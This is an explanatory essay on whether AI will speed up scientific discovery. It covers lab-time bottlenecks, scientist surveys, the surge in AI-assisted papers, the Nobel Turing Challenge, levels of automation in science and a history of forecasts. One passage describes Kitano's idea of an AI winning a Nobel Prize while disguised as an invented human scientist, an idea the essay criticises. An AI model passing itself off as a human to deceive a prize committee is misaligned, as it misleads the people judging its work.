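If experiments take 40% of a project's time, instant thinking would make the project at most 2.5 times faster. Thinking ten times faster would already provide most of that gain. Beyond that, a cleverer machine helps little unless it also changes the experiments.

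A laboratory can run many projects side by side, so total output could rise by more than 2.5 times, but that requires more laboratories. If every discovery needs a fixed amount of laboratory work and the world's laboratory capacity grows by 6% a year, then with b at 3, growth cannot settle above 2% a year, even if the number of AI researchers rises by 30%.

King has long insisted on this. "You can't just think about science and get the right answer," he said in the interview. He thinks many AI companies underestimate the problem because they have been so successful with simulations. He compares today's laboratories, each with a few researchers and students, to a cottage industry, and wants to replace them with automated factories of science.

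Automation reduces only some of the delay. Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, points out that cells still need time to grow and chemical reactions still need time to finish. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, tells Hall that most experiments people can automate are in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Cao's example is nuclear fusion, where a single experiment may cost so much that nobody is willing to learn by repeated failure.

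*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) describes each biomedical test as slow, expensive and only partly informative. A machine that receives a few ambiguous results a month will learn from its mistakes much more slowly than one that works on proofs.

#### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, give early evidence that the delay has moved towards the laboratory. The team, mostly from Google and its partner institutions, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. But 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

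Among scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. This would tend to exaggerate the benefits of AI. It might also exaggerate the backlog, because the people who use AI most have the most new ideas to test.

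OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages about science. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but Liao and colleagues caution that faster work on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain slow.

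#### Fewer and better experiments

A good idea can save laboratory work. Cao suggests that if physical tests are the bottleneck, machines should aim to learn from one or two experiments what used to take ten. If better hypotheses halved the laboratory time in the example above, from 40% of the original project to 20%, the maximum speedup would double from 2.5 times to five times.

Two cases from Google DeepMind suggest this can happen. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's hypothesis-generating system, without telling it his unpublished answer. Within two days the system ranked the same explanation first. It had not proved the explanation, but having the right hypothesis at the start could have saved the team years.

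Gary Peltz at Stanford used the same system to look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. In tests on human liver cells, two of the three drugs Co-Scientist chose worked, and neither of the two Peltz chose himself did. A comparison of five drugs is far too small to show that the system chooses better than an expert, and Google DeepMind selected both stories to publicise its own product. They still illustrate how AI could ease the shortage of laboratory time as well as add to it.

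### More papers on fewer subjects

AI could also speed up individual scientists without speeding up science. The essay *Could AI slow science?* warns that what benefits individual researchers may not benefit them collectively.

The best-known evidence is a study of about 41 million papers that Evans, who also worked on the ageing research, published in *Nature* in January 2026 with Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li. Scientists who used AI tools published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a fall of nearly 5% in the range of topics studied and a 22% fall in how much scientists engaged with one another's work.

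Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the tools probably do not explain the whole difference in output. Most of the papers also predate today's research agents, which can move between subjects more easily than a program built for one kind of data. But AI could plausibly cause the narrowing, because the tools need data and so draw researchers to questions that already have plenty of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology.

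A fall of 5% is small compared with a threefold rise in papers. But if the extra effort goes into the same subjects, their easier discoveries will run out sooner, as happened with computer chips. Machines would then reproduce the human preference for safe work, which they might have avoided.

The growing number of papers also takes up people's time. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, published by arXiv, called the cap a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, despite the cap.

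Some of those papers may be valuable, and a doubling of submissions doesn't mean that research has become worse. If AI doubles the number of papers and the number of good ones rises by half, science gains, but the share of good papers falls by a quarter. Readers who can't quickly tell which papers are good will have to read more to find each one.

### Smith's golden age

Smith argues that AI removes human limits on research, because the supply of researchers can now grow as fast as companies build computers, and machines learn a field almost at once and change direction more easily than people. He doesn't claim that AI has already reversed the decline. He describes drug research at Anthropic, a possible treatment for neurodegenerative disease from OpenAI and work on fusion reactors at Google, but calls these efforts minor and preliminary. Much of the drug research has not yet reached patients.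 He expects the next few decades to be extraordinary, though he allows that AI may eventually run into diminishing returns.

He is right about the supply of thinking, where the evidence is strongest. Training time and falling average ability restrict human research, but neither restricts copies of a model in the same way. His argument is weaker where it treats an AI agent as a whole researcher, because many discoveries also require a laboratory. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the Google survey, expresses a similar view in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). He thinks the tasks AI still does poorly continue to limit discovery.

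Smith also expects a self-reinforcing cycle, in which scientific advances make the economy richer and so pay for more AI. Suppose a 1% advance in technology raises income by 1% and so pays for 1% more research. In the growth equation, with b at 3, that research eventually advances technology by another third of 1%, which leads to a further ninth, and so on. These advances add up to 1.5%, so the cycle amplifies progress but doesn't sustain itself. To keep going, each 1% advance would have to increase research effort by at least 3%. Cheaper computing and better AI might increase the thinking done in research by that much, but laboratories would have to become cheaper as well.

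Other researchers are more guarded about forecasts like Smith's. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), written seven months before Smith's essay, calls the group "cautiously ambivalent" about similar predictions from the heads of AI companies. Tadepalli argues in Asterisk that markets are the obstacle to growth. This is another reason for caution, because the argument would apply to a machine's discoveries as much as to a person's.

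## When is it expected to happen, and how have past forecasts fared?

King's forecast of "sooner or later" has no date, so events in any given year can't prove it wrong. The Nobel Turing Challenge, which he helps to organise, has a deadline of 2050. Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and chief executive of Sony AI, founded the challenge.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Kitano (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, proposed building an AI system that could make biomedical discoveries "worthy of a Nobel Prize and far beyond". He set no deadline there, but he did in a Japanese article published the same spring. An English translation appears in *Proposals from Visionary Council*, by Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues, a set of ideas for a Japanese government research programme. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, stated the goal in its present form as developing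 AI that can work autonomously, "make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050".

The machine must make discoveries in large numbers, choose its own research topics and explain why its results matter. Repeating an old discovery would not count, although it would in the test Hassabis proposed with general relativity. Kitano adds that the goal doesn't imply that machines will make all major discoveries. The challenge could therefore succeed while people still did most of the best science.

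Kitano's date of 2050 is a target, and he had already chosen the same year for RoboCup, a competition he founded in the 1990s to build robot footballers that can beat the World Cup winners. In his proposal to the government, he says that a deadline makes it easier to set milestones, but he doesn't estimate how long the work should take. He also asks for support, and warns that the first country or company to succeed would gain an overwhelming advantage.

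#### Human limits and exhaustive search

Kitano's case for the project starts from the limits of human thinking. Researchers publish more than a million biomedical papers a year, so nobody can keep up. The papers also leave out details. In Kitano's example, a sentence describes one protein exporting others from a cell's nucleus but doesn't specify where they go. Readers fill such gaps from their own knowledge, and may do so differently. If three papers in a thousand contradict the rest, few people will notice them, let alone work out whether they are mistakes or the first signs of a discovery.

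Coarse categories also cause problems. Doctors may give one name to 20 diseases with similar symptoms but different causes. A drug that cures one of them could then look useless in a trial that also includes patients with the other 19.

Kitano's remedy is to generate and test as many hypotheses as possible. He argues that scientists need to ask the right question only because they are short of time and money, and that a machine that investigates every question will also investigate the right one. Such a machine would avoid what Kitano calls the horizon problem. The early results that lead to a great discovery may look unimportant, so a scientist who follows only promising leads may give up too soon.

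Taken literally, the plan is impossible even for yeast. Its roughly 6,000 genes form about 18 million pairs and 36 billion groups of three. Testing one hypothesis per pair, at one experimental cycle each, would take Genesis 49 years at its planned 1,000 cycles a day. Testing the groups of three would take nearly 100,000 years.

Kitano recognises that science has a possibly infinite number of hypotheses, that its data are often inaccurate, and that experiments require more resources than moves in a game. He concludes that a machine will have to test a sample of hypotheses. But choosing a good sample requires judging which hypotheses are worth testing, and exhaustive search was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

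He takes encouragement from games, where massive computing succeeded after experts had dismissed it. But Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and a computer checking a billion a second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10^26 of them. AlphaGo won because it had learned which moves were worth considering, so its victory is evidence for learning and computing power, not for checking every possibility.

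#### Fooling the prize committee

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its written conversation could pass for a person's. Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge applies a similar test to science. In his slides, *Creating the Engine of Scientific Discovery*, Kitano imagines the Nobel committee giving the prize to an AI system "without noticing it is an AI system". A developer could invent a scientist with publications and an online identity. Kitano's 2021 article compares this with Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of Bitcoin, whose identity was still unknown at the time. Kitano would consider the challenge practically achieved once somebody had to alert the committee to possible confusion about the candidates.

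The disguise makes this a worse test of scientific ability, because a machine that made a great discovery openly would fail it. The committee might also need a warning about fake scientists long before any of them deserved a prize.

For a machine to win a Nobel Prize by 2050, the committee would also have to act unusually quickly. The average wait for a prize is now more than 25 years, so a typical prize in 2050 would reward work from the early 2020s. One of the two winners of the 2026 chemistry prize was 95, as 机器之心's *刚刚，诺贝尔化学奖揭晓！95岁的他等了25年* (2026) reports. Machines are not currently eligible, according to Scientific American. Kitano calls the prize a symbol of the quality he wants, so it is fairer to ask whether a machine will make a discovery of that quality by 2050.

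#### Where the challenge stands in 2026

No machine has met the challenge. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and half of that year's chemistry prize went to people for their work on AI. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 may be as important as many that have won prizes, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and people chose the problems.

The organisers continue to hold workshops. The fourth took place in Tokyo in 2024, according to OIST's *4th Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop*. Indian and Japanese researchers met for another in 2025. The Systems Biology Institute's *Bridging Excellence in AI Science* describes that workshop as a way to build research partnerships, and the website Academic Jobs reports that a paper on its lessons appeared on 22 April 2026.

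### Levels of automation

A single deadline doesn't show whether progress is on schedule. King and Zenil therefore proposed six levels of automation in science, modelled on the car industry's levels of self-driving. They also reported when participants in the first Nobel Turing workshop, in 2020, expected most of the levels to become widespread. The dates below are counted from the workshop.

| Level | What the machine does | Example | Widespread by |
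|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Science before computers | – |
| One | Calculations for a problem that people have fully described | Finding planets in data from the Kepler space telescope | – |
| Two | One important part of the research cycle | Running a weather forecast with a model that people made | 2025 |
| Three | Chooses or builds a model from possibilities that people supply | Software that picks the best model for a set of data | 2025 |
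| Four | Generates and explores hypotheses, using knowledge that people supply at the start | Robot scientists | 2030–2035 |
| Five | The whole cycle, at least as well as a human scientist | None yet | 2040–2050 |

The levels measure how little people do, regardless of how good the science is. Adam is at Level Four although its findings about yeast are modest, while a Level One program can contribute to a major discovery in astronomy. Level Five, however, requires both complete independence and the ability of a human scientist, so a machine that did poor research entirely on its own would not fit any level.

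Experts also disagree about how to classify existing machines. King and Zenil place robot scientists at Level Four, but Kitano calls Adam and Eve automated and "not autonomous", because people designed both the problem and the process in detail.

Only the forecast for Levels Two and Three has reached its deadline. Level Two was an easy prediction, since King and Zenil's own example, weather forecasting, was already routine. It is doubtful that the Level Three prediction came true. Google's Empirical Research Assistant, which writes and selects programs to meet a goal that people set, seems to qualify, but Google described it only in 2025. The academic scientists in OpenAI's data mostly used ChatGPT for reading and writing, which is closer to Level One. Level Three systems therefore seem to have existed by 2025, but there is no good evidence that they were widespread. King and Zenil wrote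 "within the next five years" in 2023, so the deadline could be read as 2028.

There is no agreed way to count such systems. The AI4Science Community, which ran a workshop at a machine learning conference in 2026, says the field still lacks shared definitions to distinguish real milestones from marketing.

Mathematics may be ahead of schedule. King and Zenil suggest that a theorem prover would reach Level Four if it could keep producing new theorems without new data. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results, most of them from a single prompt. This comes close to Level Four, four years before the earliest forecast date for widespread use.

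### Forecasts that are still open

Several people have predicted when AI will match the best scientists. Scientific American quoted forecasts from King and Sam Rodriques, head of the research laboratory FutureHouse, in October 2025. Huxiu summarised Cao's view in August 2026. King and Zenil attribute a forecast of a much longer wait to the physicist Frank Wilczek, and King was already citing it in 2011.

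Anthropic's poll *The AI expectations gap*, published on 16 October 2026, compares the views of the company's staff with those of the American public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events) about a broader milestone, AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

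| Who | Forecast | Date | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilczek, by 2011 | The best physicist will be a machine in 100 years | About 2110 | Works in the profession that machines would overtake |
| Rodriques, 2025 | AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest" | 2030 | His laboratory builds AI for science |
| King, 2025 | AI will almost certainly be good enough to win; "The question is if it will take 50 years or 10" | 2035–2075 | Builds robot scientists |
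| Cao, 2026 | Independent Nobel-level work is at least 20 to 30 years away | 2046–2056 or later | Co-founded a company that applies AI to science |
| Anthropic staff, 2026 | 91% of those who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery | By 2030 | Their employer develops and sells AI |
| US adults, 2026 | 39% expect the same | By 2030 | Varies |
| Institute's panel, 2026 | The broader milestone, assuming it comes this century | 2050 (median expert), 2047 (median superforecaster) | Varies |

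The forecasts concern different events. A machine might become capable of a Nobel-level discovery in 2030, make one in 2035 and receive the prize for it in 2060. The institute's milestone is harder still, because it covers lawyers and accountants as well as scientists. Someone could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and the broader milestone only around 2050 without contradiction.

The phrase "assuming it comes this century" also makes the panel's dates sound more confident than they are. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 70% chance of arriving this century and a 35% chance of arriving by 2050. The forecaster's median date, assuming it arrives this century, is 2050, but they still think it probably won't have happened by then. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical discoveries.

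Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve. The staff may know more about that, since some of them work with unreleased models. But they also work for a company whose success depends on rapid progress, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from optimism.

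King's range includes Kitano's deadline and the whole of Cao's minimum. Cao thinks AI still needs reliable causal reasoning, long-term memory and the ability to keep learning. He also doubts that a computer can form a truly new concept. For example, he thinks a language model that had never learned any mathematics could not arrive at the idea of number from seeing three geese, four birds and five trees, and that perhaps no computation could. If he is right, even 300 years won't be enough. His company supplements a language model with rules about how concepts relate to each other, so he has a commercial reason to stress both what language models lack and what AI can do.

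Other researchers in the Scientific American article were sceptical but gave no dates. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks that AI can accelerate science but that the idea of a machine making a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists is hype. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California expects such discoveries to remain distant if language models keep drawing attention away from other kinds of AI.

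Some Nobel laureates expect AI to change science without replacing scientists. In 快科技's *诺奖得主：AI将抹平科学家年龄差距 30年后年轻人一年或完成前辈一生工作* (2026), Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 chemistry prize, predicts that by 2056 a young scientist with AI agents may do in a year what took his generation a lifetime. AFP's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026) reports that two winners of the 2026 medicine prize welcomed AI as a new beginning for science, provided that researchers use it as a tool and don't rely on it entirely.

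### Forecasts that came too early

The best-known failed forecasts date from the beginning of AI research. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later helped to develop BACON, predicted that within ten years a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", and that one would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". He had recently helped to write one of the first theorem-proving programs, so he was forecasting the success of his own field.

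Deep Blue beat the world chess champion 40 years after Simon's speech, rather than within the ten he predicted. The theorem he predicted is harder to date. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for about 60 years, but people had supplied the conjecture, so the program did not "discover" it. OpenAI's refutation of Erdős's conjecture, in 2026, is a stronger candidate because the model found that the expected answer was wrong. Simon's prediction about the theorem was therefore about 30 years too early if EQP's proof counts, and nearly 60 if only OpenAI's result does.

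In 1965 he went further and predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". The institute's panel now expects a narrower capability around 2050.

Early researchers could be too pessimistic about methods even when too optimistic about dates. Kitano and colleagues quote a 1963 book, *Computers and Thought*, which said that brute-force computing "just won't do" for any but the most trivial problems, but Deep Blue later won at chess largely through fast search.

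### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

More recently, some of the people who expected most from AI in science underestimated language models. In 2023 King and Zenil described systems such as ChatGPT as "giant lookup tables", built from text on the internet, whose abilities could give "a false impression of intelligence". They also argued that no ordinary neural network could learn to add from examples alone, because no finite set of examples could include the infinitely many possible sums.

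That argument would also imply that children can't learn to add, since they too see only a finite number of sums. Children learn to add because they work out the rule. King and Zenil would reply that neural networks don't find rules, but then their conclusion depends on that assumption and not on the number of sums.

The description of ChatGPT as a lookup table has also held up poorly. A lookup table can't contain a proof that nobody has written, and within about three years a language model had refuted Erdős's conjecture. King and Zenil did allow that these systems combine existing text, but if combining text can produce an answer that generations of mathematicians missed, "lookup table" is a misleading name.

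In a preprint from the same year, Zenil and colleagues, including King and Kitano, wrote that neural networks were "unlikely to be useful in the process of hypothesis generation". They reasoned that a network trained on old hypotheses would not search freely for new ones. But they also suggested that language models could construct "unique hypotheses". Co-Scientist's answer to Penadés's question about drug resistance suggests that this more hopeful view was closer to the truth.

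King and Kitano quickly noticed the success of language models. In October 2023 they gave the opening talks at a workshop whose programme, WASP's *WASF detailed schedule* (2023), calls that success "surprising" because the models have no explicit model of the world. By February 2024, King was arguing that language models could supply robot scientists with hypotheses.

Having a stake in AI doesn't always make forecasters too optimistic. King had spent decades building machines that reason with explicit logic, and Zenil works on methods that look for the causes behind data. In their 2023 essay, they complained that alternatives to neural networks received too little attention and funding. They had reasons to be optimistic about AI in general but pessimistic about neural networks, which were about to succeed.
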